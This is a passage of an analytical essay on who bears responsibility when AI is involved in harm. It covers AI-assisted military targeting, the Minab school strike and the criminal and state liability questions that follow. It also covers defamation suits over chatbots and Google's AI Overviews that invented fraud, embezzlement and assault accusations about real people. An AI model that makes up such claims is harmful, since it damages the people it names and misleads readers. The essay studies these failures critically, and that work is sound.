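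The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, identified a weakness in the system after the fighting of May 2021. The Gospel had data on what analysts considered a target but lacked data on what they had ruled out, because the military had discarded that intelligence. Each human refusal could have taught the system what a mistake looked like. (The institute's vice-president hoped that the military had since corrected this.)

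Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian. According to the officers, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved Lavender for wide use after a sample of the list proved 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and added nothing except a "stamp of approval".

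The military disputes this. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It describes the "system" as only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

The military and the officers could disagree on some points without either having lied. The military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, and people under pressure often break directives. Officers can also use a database meant for cross-referencing intelligence as a target list. But the two accounts directly contradict each other on whether the software itself identified men as militants, and outsiders cannot settle that without the military's records. Testimony from six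 officers is better evidence than testimony from one, although all six spoke to the same journalists.

If the officers' figures are right, people spent about 206 hours reviewing the list of 37,000 names, at 20 seconds per name. The last column below assumes that 100 people share the work.

| Time per name | Total | Each reviewer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 minute | 617 hours | 6 hours |
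| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 62 hours |

An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 wrong names. Israel did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. The calculation also applies one officer's pace to the entire list, and nobody outside the military knows whether that pace was typical. The error rate depends on what the military counted as a correct match, which is hard to judge when a person is only loosely connected to an armed group.

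Still, the table suggests that longer checks were possible. Kohavi described the target division as having hundreds of officers and soldiers. A hundred of them could have spent ten minutes on every name and finished in about eight working days. They had other work, and new names kept arriving, but spending 20 seconds on a name instead of ten minutes was partly a choice about staffing and how quickly to bomb.

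One of the officers defended the short checks by saying that in wartime it isn't worth investing time and people in every junior militant, so you accept the machine's margin of error. This is a serious argument, and an army could make the same choice without AI. But it concerns policy, which an analyst working through a queue of names cannot settle. The officers said the military preferred to attack low-ranking men at home and typically used unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house. A strike on a correctly identified man could therefore still kill his family.

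According to a senior military source quoted by the Guardian, the approving officer also had the help of an algorithm that estimated how many civilians remained in a building and displayed the result as green, yellow or red. An officer who relied on Lavender to name the target and on this algorithm to estimate the number of civilians would have contributed little judgement of his own to the strike.

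On this evidence, the commanders made more of the decision than the reviewers did, because they accepted a known error rate, permitted brief checks and allowed strikes on the homes of junior fighters. The reviewer is closer to a moral crumple zone, but not a perfect example of one, because he understood his situation and the operators at Three Mile Island did not. He knew that his check was nearly worthless and kept approving targets.

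### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that President Trump blamed Iran at first, but that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

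The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images indicate that the school was fully walled off by 2017. An image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

Why the US bombed the school is less certain. In March the New York Times reported preliminary findings that US Central Command (Centcom) had created the coordinates for its attack from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. ARY News relayed those findings in *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) and wrote that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the Pentagon still had not done so publicly by September. Officials also said that people, not AI, were at fault.

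A fuller account appeared in Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relied on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation. They described a series of missed chances:

- As early as 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system that did not connect to the main database used for targeting. (Bloomberg had reported this in June.)
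- The database still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. That entry went into the Maven Smart System, software made by the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
- The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. With Maven, they did much of that work in minutes.
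- Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.
- The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News give much the same account, but both took it from Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm it. The officials may also have had reasons to spread the blame.

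Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had been to blame. Two people who knew its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it has already found some. Such a check was therefore feasible, though Palantir may not have promised one.

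The claim that people were at fault is compatible with this account, because relying too much on software and failing to update a database are both human mistakes. Unlike in the reports about Lavender, no algorithm is known to have misidentified the school. Human analysts had classified the site correctly when it was a military compound, and nobody updated the entry when it stopped being one. The entry had been wrong for years before Centcom drew up its list, so slower, more traditional procedures had also failed to catch the error.

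If the officials are right, the AI sped up the process and gave the people involved false reassurance. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all taken part in assessing a target. If each assumes that the software or someone earlier has checked that the information is current, a target can pass through every approval without anyone checking. The commander who approved the Minab target may have thought carefully about whether to bomb a Revolutionary Guard facility, but he didn't decide to bomb a school, because nobody had asked him to consider that. Whether that excuses him depends on Thompson's question of what he should have known, and a commander who receives 1,000 targets at short notice should expect some entries to be out of date.

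Centcom's civilian-harm team, at its former size of ten, could have checked 1,000 targets for ten minutes each in roughly two working days, or about 167 hours of work in total. Ten minutes is too short for a full study of who lives near a target, but long enough to look at a recent satellite image. The Los Angeles Times notes that it is unclear whether the team's review would have raised doubts about this site.

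United Nations investigators were harsher in September. They wrote that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that this failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Whether anyone could be convicted is a separate legal question. The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

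The Pentagon's full investigation began in March, and the officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported in July that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump said the next day that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

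In November Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, tried to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, partly over the Minab strike, but fell eight votes short of forcing the resolution to the House floor. Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) still relied on the March press report to explain the strike. By December the Pentagon had apparently not published its investigation.

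The military had made more progress with an inquiry into its own losses. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a nearly 400-page report on an attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. The Army had not published that report either, but in November it briefed several of the families, one of them for about three hours. Some found the answers unsatisfactory. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the families were at least a forum, because an officer had to explain himself to them. No similar briefing for the Minab families is publicly known.

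### Somalia before and after Maven

Looking at many strikes together might show whether AI makes approvals better or worse, even if the details of each strike are secret. Airwars and The Intercept tried this for Somalia in November 2026, comparing the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Shabibi, who wrote the analysis, took the arrival date from Manson's book and the strike data from Airwars' long-running records of alleged US strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, including the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

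| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from there being more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so reflect a higher rate of deaths per strike, but with numbers this small, a few unusually deadly strikes could explain the difference.

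One would expect a system meant to find more targets faster to increase strikes, but other changes could have had the same effect. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The White House would neither confirm nor deny this. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

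The timing suggests that the rule change mattered. The Soufan Center, a security research group, linked the faster pace of strikes to the new rules. It counted 31 publicly reported strikes in 2017, already a record, and Maven arrived only in the last month of that year. The comparison also mixes the effects of Maven and the rule change, because the period before Maven includes about nine months under the looser rules.

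Airwars' counts are uncertain too, but the official figures were worse. In 2019 US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. On the same day, Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. That April the command admitted that a strike a year earlier had killed civilians, which it had denied until then, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2018).

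Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, despite its advocates' claims, but he does not claim that it caused the increase. That is a fair reading of the figures, though they cannot rule out a benefit, since harm under the looser rules might have risen even more without the software. The first Maven models also seem to have been poor. Manson reports that they detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models were first trained on drone footage from there.

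The Somali data have a more basic limitation as evidence of who decides. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes on targets that Maven suggested with strikes on targets that people found themselves. They also can't learn how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions. Authority to approve strikes changed at about the same time as the technology, so a less careful approval might reflect a more junior officer, a looser rule or too much trust in the software.

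### Ukraine, Iraq and the missing record

In July 2026 a drone in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, reportedly chose its own target. If so, nobody approved that target, and the last human decision was to launch the drone or to switch on its ability to select targets. Whoever made that decision is like Himmelreich's commander, who controls the risk but not who the victim is.

The report is difficult for outsiders to verify, as was the United Nations panel's claim about the Kargu-2 in Libya. A drone that picks a vehicle by itself may look exactly like one whose operator picked the vehicle seconds before the signal failed. Witnesses and wreckage can show what the drone hit, but investigators would probably need its software settings and communications records to find out who or what chose the target.

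Even an army may lack that information about its own strikes. The US military has said it could not determine whether it had used AI in certain strikes in Iraq in 2024. If the military cannot tell, even an investigator with full access may have nothing to examine. Secrecy is a different problem. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted remains classified, which implies that someone may know it, and a judge or inspector with the right clearance might be able to see it.

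The statement may be due more to how the military now works than to carelessness. When a system like Maven combines drone video, satellite images and text for everyone involved in an operation, "Was AI used?" may not have a yes-or-no answer. AI might have cleaned up an image, translated a message or ranked one site above another. More specific questions would be easier to answer, such as whether software first proposed the target and whether the officer who approved it knew that.

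### What would show that an approval was a real decision

Critics most often cite review time, which is useful mainly for showing that an officer did not make the decision. Twenty seconds is too short to examine the evidence against someone the officer has not studied, but a ten-minute review proves little if the officer spends it rereading the software's own summary. A quick approval can also be a real decision if the officer has been studying the target for a week.

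The refusal rate is more informative when someone has also measured the system's errors. By the reported figures, Lavender listed 37,000 names, 3,700 of them wrongly. If reviewers had rejected 1 per cent of the names, they could have removed at most 370 of the wrong ones, leaving at least nine in ten on the list. But a higher rate does not prove that reviewers were checking well, because rejecting 10 per cent of the names at random would also remove only about 370 of the wrong ones.

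A more direct method is to test reviewers with targets known to be wrong. During training, or in a part of the system that cannot launch an attack, an army could mix disused bases, schools and misidentified people with genuine targets and count how many the reviewers approve. This comes close to showing what an officer would have done with a bad suggestion. It would also show whether automation bias affects the people who do the job, which can otherwise only be inferred from experiments on volunteers. Reviewers might be more alert if they suspected a test, so they would probably make more mistakes in real operations than the results suggest.

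Reviewers also need information that the software did not use. If a reviewer checks a Maven target against the same outdated entry that Maven used, the check cannot confirm what the building is. For Minab, a recent image or the 2019 analyst's note would have provided an independent check. Reviewers must also be able to act on their doubts. It therefore matters whether officers who refused targets got support from their superiors or lost their posts, and whether anyone later sent the same target to a more compliant colleague.

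The best evidence of whether an officer made the decision on a particular strike would be a log made at the time. It would record what the software proposed, which items the officer opened, how long she looked at them, and the reason she gave for agreeing. Without that reason, a careful approval and an automatic one can look the same. If Centcom kept such a log for its first-day targets, it would show whether anyone opened an image of the Minab site recent enough to include the football pitch.

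## Whether the law of war can hold anyone liable for an AI-assisted attack

Even a complete log of the Minab strike would not by itself show that anyone had committed a war crime, because a criminal court would also need to know what the officers believed when they approved the strike. A state's duty to compensate depends much less on what anyone believed or intended, and it can exist even if none of the state's officers is guilty.

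### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. A conviction requires both the prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which under the default rule in Article 30 means intent and knowledge. Knowledge means awareness that a fact is true or that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

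An officer who bombs a building she knows to be a school meets this test. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a hypothetical cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals for military targets. He also meets the test, because he wants the hospitals hit, and the machine's role in choosing them does not change his guilt.

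An officer who bombs a school because a computer has labelled it a barracks means to hit the building, but she does not mean to attack civilians or know that she is doing so. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, treat this as a mistake of fact and ask whether it was reasonable for her to rely on the machine. On a strict reading of the Rome Statute, though, even an unreasonable mistake protects her from liability if it was honest, because she still did not intend to attack civilians.

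Liability therefore depends largely on whether recklessness is enough. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason, unlike a negligent person, who fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo and held that recklessness could suffice. In 2008 ICC judges, who apply different rules, read the crime of attacking civilians as requiring direct intent. Scharf and Bazzy side with scholars who think Article 30 leaves room for *dolus eventualis*, a concept close to recklessness, in which a person foresees a harm as possible and accepts it.

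The dispute could determine whether the general in another of Coco's examples is liable. He knows that his autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but he is under pressure to get results, so he dismisses the warnings and lets it operate independently in a city, where it destroys a school. He took a known risk, but he may not have known that the weapon would hit civilians this time. Coco notes that some lawyers would consider the knowledge requirement met if an army used a system in surroundings so unlike those it was trained for that it would predictably fail.

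Whether someone "knew" can also depend on how many strikes a prosecutor counts. If a program is wrong about one building in ten, an officer who approves a single target takes a 10 per cent risk. A minister who approves 50 targets can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one is wrong, assuming the errors are independent. A prosecutor might argue that the minister therefore knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. But the same reasoning would make almost any large bombing campaign criminal, so judges would probably resist it. They could also say that expecting some mistakes is different from directing an attack against civilians.

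Armies must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying a target before attacking it. Breaking this rule is unlawful but is not in itself a war crime, as the lawyer Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). But it can be evidence of one, because a gross failure to check may suggest that officers intended the result or accepted the risk. Bo thought the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be difficult to argue otherwise.

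She gave that opinion in March, before officials described how an outdated database entry had misled Centcom. If their account is right, it supports an accusation of negligence better than one of intent. It would support recklessness if someone realised that nobody was checking the entries and went ahead anyway. Bo also argued that planners can set such software to flag old data, so not doing this would itself breach the duty of precaution. But Palantir reportedly added a check for inconsistent intelligence only after the strike, so it is unclear how much the planners could have relied on the software to catch old data.

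### Heller and Bo on mistakes that nobody punishes

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, accepts that nobody may be guilty when an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake. In a 2023 article, he argued that this is not a special objection to such weapons, because the law already excuses human soldiers for similar mistakes. A soldier is not a war criminal for attacking a bus while "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank", or because a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions. Heller thinks the accountability gap matters only if it is larger than when states use human soldiers alone. He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets, partly because they lack human emotions and biases.

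Bo replied in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), where AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems. She concedes that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished but objects to treating this as inevitable. Calling a strike a "mistake" can hide failures throughout an organisation. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can avoid feeling responsible. The person who prepares the target may feel that the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes he acted on good information.

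Bo also rejects the comparison between people and machines because armies mostly combine the two. An error may begin with an engineer's assumption about suspicious behaviour and lead to an attack because an officer approved it too quickly. The comparison is also hard to make, since statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, a machine's accuracy on a test sample may not carry over to the next battle, and states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate.

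Bo's criticism weakens Heller's prediction that the gap will shrink, but for the same reason she can't show that it will grow. Hathaway and Khan's description does not depend on AI, which supports Heller's claim that the problem is not specific to machines. Bo's best argument is that AI adds people and stages at which errors can combine. That is plausible, but we can't tell from it how much the gap would grow.

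Heller would need to show more than a lower error rate. If a weapon makes half as many errors per strike but lets an army strike ten times as often, there will be five times as many mistaken strikes. Even if machines add nothing to the existing accountability gap, the gap may be worth closing. On the other hand, a machine has no desire for revenge, so replacing soldiers with machines might prevent some deliberate murders.

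Bo expects criminal law to focus more on people who fail to supervise a system and on whether they could foresee the risk. This change could also apply to human errors, which would address Heller's objection. But soldiers could then face prison for risky decisions they made quickly and in good faith, so courts would have to distinguish recklessness from bad luck in war.

### Commanders whose subordinates are software

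The doctrine of command responsibility already punishes something like negligence. A military commander is guilty if forces under his effective control commit crimes that he knew or should have known about, and he fails to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute sets a higher standard for civilian superiors, such as ministers, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

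A commander can be held liable for failing to supervise a subordinate only if the subordinate committed a crime. On the usual view, software cannot commit one because it has neither intent nor knowledge. An analyst who honestly trusts the software has not committed one either, so her commander is not liable on this basis, however badly he supervised her.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to solve this by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's traditional duties are to train subordinates, prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean proper design and testing, and prevention would mean monitoring the system and being able to stop it. Discipline would apply to the people behind it. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, since each controls part of what the system does.

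Treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate" would make it risky for a commander to use one he had never tested, but it stretches the doctrine of command responsibility a long way. Even Scharf and Bazzy agree that software lacks the intent a crime requires. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and a defence lawyer would surely object that a "digital subordinate" is an analogy. The doctrine also requires effective control, and a programmer who left the project a year ago cannot stop an attack today. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that it is hard to show what a commander should have known about an opaque system.

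A new offence of deploying a weapon without adequate testing or supervision would cover the same commanders without treating software as a soldier. Scharf and Bazzy prefer to adapt existing law because governments are reluctant to accept new limits, and because renegotiating the treaties might weaken their existing protections.

### Accomplices and suppliers

Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and the people who knowingly contribute to their use as accessories. They reject strict liability for war crimes. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the ICC convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. He did not carry out the killings himself, but he supplied weapons and support knowing that the fighters were likely to commit crimes.

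The comparison fails on intent, because Katanga helped people who meant to attack civilians. Under the provision the court used, an accessory must contribute to the crime of a group with a common purpose, and must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends the crime. An army that honestly believes it is bombing barracks does not intend to attack civilians, and a computer cannot supply that intention. Scharf and Bazzy also change their standard from people who knowingly contribute to people who "knew or should have known", which would cover people who were only careless.

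Katanga's case is more useful against those who help an army that really is attacking civilians, including its suppliers. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), published in October on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, examines suppliers' criminal liability under the Rome Statute. The ICC can try individuals but not companies. According to *Of Code and Consequence*, a proposal to let it try companies was defeated, but courts have held industrialists individually responsible. In the Zyklon B case of 1946, for example, a British military court convicted the owner of a firm that had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, and his deputy, because they knew what the gas was for.

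A company that sells targeting software usually knows only that some strikes will go wrong. The Rome Statute's main rule on aiding a crime requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An executive who wants the contract and is indifferent to how the army uses the software may not meet that test. The rule used to convict Germain Katanga requires only knowledge of the group's intention, so it could be easier to apply if the army has a criminal purpose and the executive knows about it.

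A supplier's knowledge can change after the sale. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, notes that many AI products need monitoring and updates while armies are using them. An engineer who receives reports of bombed homes and keeps refining the same system knows much more than one who sold it and left. However, the extent of a developer's access after deployment can be disputed. *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* (Batt, 2026) describes a court case in which the Pentagon said that developers keep "privileged access" to their models in war, while the AI company Anthropic denied that it could alter its models after deployment.

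Companies can refuse to permit some military uses, but Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) observes that they can also revise their policies, so company policy is a less stable limit than law. Bruun and Goussac warn in *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) that states may depend too heavily on industry to make military AI lawful. An army still has a duty to find out who is in a building before bombing it, even if the program it uses is well designed.

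### The responsibility of the state

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, so nobody has to identify a guilty officer first. The state remains responsible even when the failure is spread across a database, a supplier and several headquarters. If its forces break the rules on precautions, the state owes reparation, which can include compensation. Coco notes that bodies of law other than criminal law may be better suited to collective or systemic harms.

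An army that did everything feasible to verify a target has not broken the rule merely by being wrong, so this is not strict liability. It may also be hard to enforce, because only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and both sides must consent to its jurisdiction. A bereaved family therefore depends on its government to act.

One state can sue another over an attack, as Iran did at the International Court of Justice after the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability, and no American officer stood trial.

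### One strike under every rule

In the imagined air strike, an army bombed a shopkeeper's house because of a second-hand phone. The people who might be liable include the program's engineers, the official who set its threshold, and the analyst and commander who approved the target.

| Route | Who might be liable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional attack on civilians | Nobody | They all believed the house was a military target |
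| Recklessness, where a court accepts it | The official, perhaps the analyst | He knew the error rate, but a court would have to find the risk unjustified; she would have to have known of it too |
| Command responsibility | Probably nobody | The commander is liable only if a subordinate, such as the analyst, committed a crime |
| "Digital subordinates" | The commander and the official, perhaps the engineers | They should have known that the program would select some homes |
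| "Digital co-perpetrators" | The official, perhaps the commander and the engineers | They are liable if they knowingly contributed to a system likely to cause unlawful strikes |
| Complicity of the supplier | Nobody | The engineers did not aim to help anyone commit a crime |
| State responsibility | The state | It is liable if the army could feasibly have checked who was using the phone |

The pilot, who knew only the coordinates, would not be liable under any route. Small changes to the story would affect the others. If the commander had read a report that the program kept selecting people with second-hand phones, and had signed without asking for another check, the case that he was reckless would be much stronger. If he had ordered the destruction of every house above the threshold, even if only civilians were inside, prosecutors could rely on ordinary criminal law without having to treat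 the program as his subordinate.

Existing criminal law therefore works best against people who wanted civilians to die or did not care whether they died. Scharf and Bazzy's proposals matter mainly for people who were merely careless, and judges would have to interpret the law most broadly to convict those people.

### Missing law, missing jurisdiction and missing will

When nobody is convicted after an attack, the reason may have nothing to do with AI. The law itself has a gap if a court with full authority and all the evidence would still have to acquit. Such a court would probably have to acquit the analyst who approved the shopkeeper's house as a target, unless the crime were redefined or judges interpreted it differently.

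A court may lack jurisdiction even when the conduct is a crime. The ICC can generally try crimes committed on the territory of its members or by their nationals. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court could not take up the Minab strike unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. Israel is not a member either, but the court treats Palestine as one. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly for their alleged responsibility as civilian superiors for attacks on civilians in Gaza. According to Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024), the case could let judges examine war crimes involving AI, if it survives challenges to jurisdiction and anyone enforces the warrants.

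In other cases a court has the authority but nobody brings charges. The ICC lacks jurisdiction over Minab, but American military courts can try American officers for unlawful killings. Bo writes that prosecutions over the conduct of hostilities are scarce partly because of a lack of political will and a belief that some mistakes are inevitable. When she wrote in 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war-crimes case over an AI-enabled targeting system.

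It can be hard to tell why no one has been charged over an attack, because the state that would prosecute usually also holds the evidence. Until the Pentagon publishes its investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the lack of charges over Minab reflects an honest mistake or an unwillingness to prosecute.

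## Who answers for falsehoods that AI systems write and spread

War-crimes trials depend on what an officer believed, and American lawsuits over false statements usually depend on what the speaker knew or should have known. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, there may be no human speaker whose beliefs a court can examine. Courts in Georgia, Munich and Delaware have dealt with this problem in different ways since 2025.

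### What defamation law asks

In American law, someone who sues for defamation must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement about them and was at fault in doing so. A statement counts as published if anyone other than the person it concerns receives it, so a chatbot's answer to a single user can qualify. Private people usually have to prove negligence. Public figures must prove actual malice, a legal term meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

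The fault requirement protects publishers who make honest mistakes, since they might otherwise avoid printing anything they could not prove. When a newspaper prints a falsehood, a court can ask what the reporter and the editor knew. But no employee writes a chatbot's sentence or sees it before the user does, and probably nobody at the company had thought about the person it described. A court can instead look for fault in how the company built and released the chatbot, or in how it responded to complaints.

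In 2023 the editor of a website about guns asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the answer wrongly described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The editor soon worked out that this was false and never printed it. Walters sued OpenAI, relying on the company's earlier conduct. In May 2025 the Georgia judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* ruled for the company without a trial.

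In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) later explained that Walters lost on the evidence, which showed that ChatGPT had displayed warnings and that a reasonable reader in the editor's position would not have believed the claim. Walters argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

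This reasoning resembles Matthias's argument that knowing a machine's error rate does not give anyone control over a particular error. It suits actual malice, which concerns a particular statement, but suits negligence less well because a company can be careless about a whole category of errors. Walters lost on negligence too, partly because he had not shown what a more careful company would have done, so a better-prepared plaintiff might succeed. His case is also weak support for a responsibility gap, because the one person known to have read the falsehood did not believe it and Walters had suffered no actual losses.

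### An injunction without fault

German courts can avoid the question of fault when the victim mainly wants a falsehood to stop. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), issued an injunction against Google at the request of two related publishing companies. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked both companies to scams.

When someone typed in the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI overview then answered "Yes", listed the supposed signs of fraud and advised readers what to do. It cited a law firm's warning, which was about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

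The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

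Google argued that it was only a search engine passing on other people's information, so it did not have to act until someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the overview was a new, newly worded statement with claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting anyone, and only Google could influence the algorithms. The court also worried that victims would have no adequate remedy under Google's argument. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims, and Google could ignore any falsehood that was not obvious.

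Google's lawyers also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people are liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. In *Google liable for hallucinations*, Marcus similarly criticizes AI companies that advertise brilliant machines and then blame users for believing them.

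The "users can check" defence would make readers a moral crumple zone, expected to catch errors in a product meant to spare them from reading the sources. The defence is stronger when the company clearly warns users, as OpenAI did in Walters's case. The Munich court found no hint in the overview's text that the overview might be unreliable.

The ruling is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. The court could order Google to stop without finding it at fault, but German law normally requires fault for damages, which the publishers did not seek. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. The court did not decide whether a company must check an overview before anyone complains, since these publishers had complained. Xpert.Digital quotes a statement that Google disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal.

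The judgment supports the view that institutions remain responsible, but only in the sense that they are liable. The publishers could win even if nobody at Google was to blame.

### Why Section 230 may not protect AI companies

In the United States, internet companies have a defence that Google lacked in Germany. Under Section 230, part of a 1996 law, no provider of an online service counts as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Someone libelled on a social network can therefore generally sue the user who wrote the post but not the network.

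Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot depends on who provided the information. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that this describes an AI company whose program makes an accusation found nowhere in its sources. He adds that Section 230 normally lets the victim sue the person who wrote the words, at least in theory, but if it covered AI output, the victim would have nobody to sue. The Munich court used much the same argument.

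The argument for protection is that a language model assembles its answers from other people's text at a user's request, and courts have often protected automated tools that sort or excerpt such text. This argument is reasonable when a chatbot accurately repeats a false claim from a website, but much weaker when the chatbot invents the claim.

Neither American case settled the question. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 against Walters, and Google did not include it among the three arguments in its motion to dismiss the Delaware case. The companies may have preferred to win on other grounds rather than risk an unfavourable precedent.

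### Starbuck's complaint to Google

In the Delaware case, conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. He lists 22 statements that its AI tools generated about him over the previous two months, including that he had sexually assaulted several women and shot a man in the leg. He says all of the statements were invented, along with the sources cited for them. Google does not claim that any of the statements were true.

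In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, but she did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win, a test that is easier to meet than the one in federal courts. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

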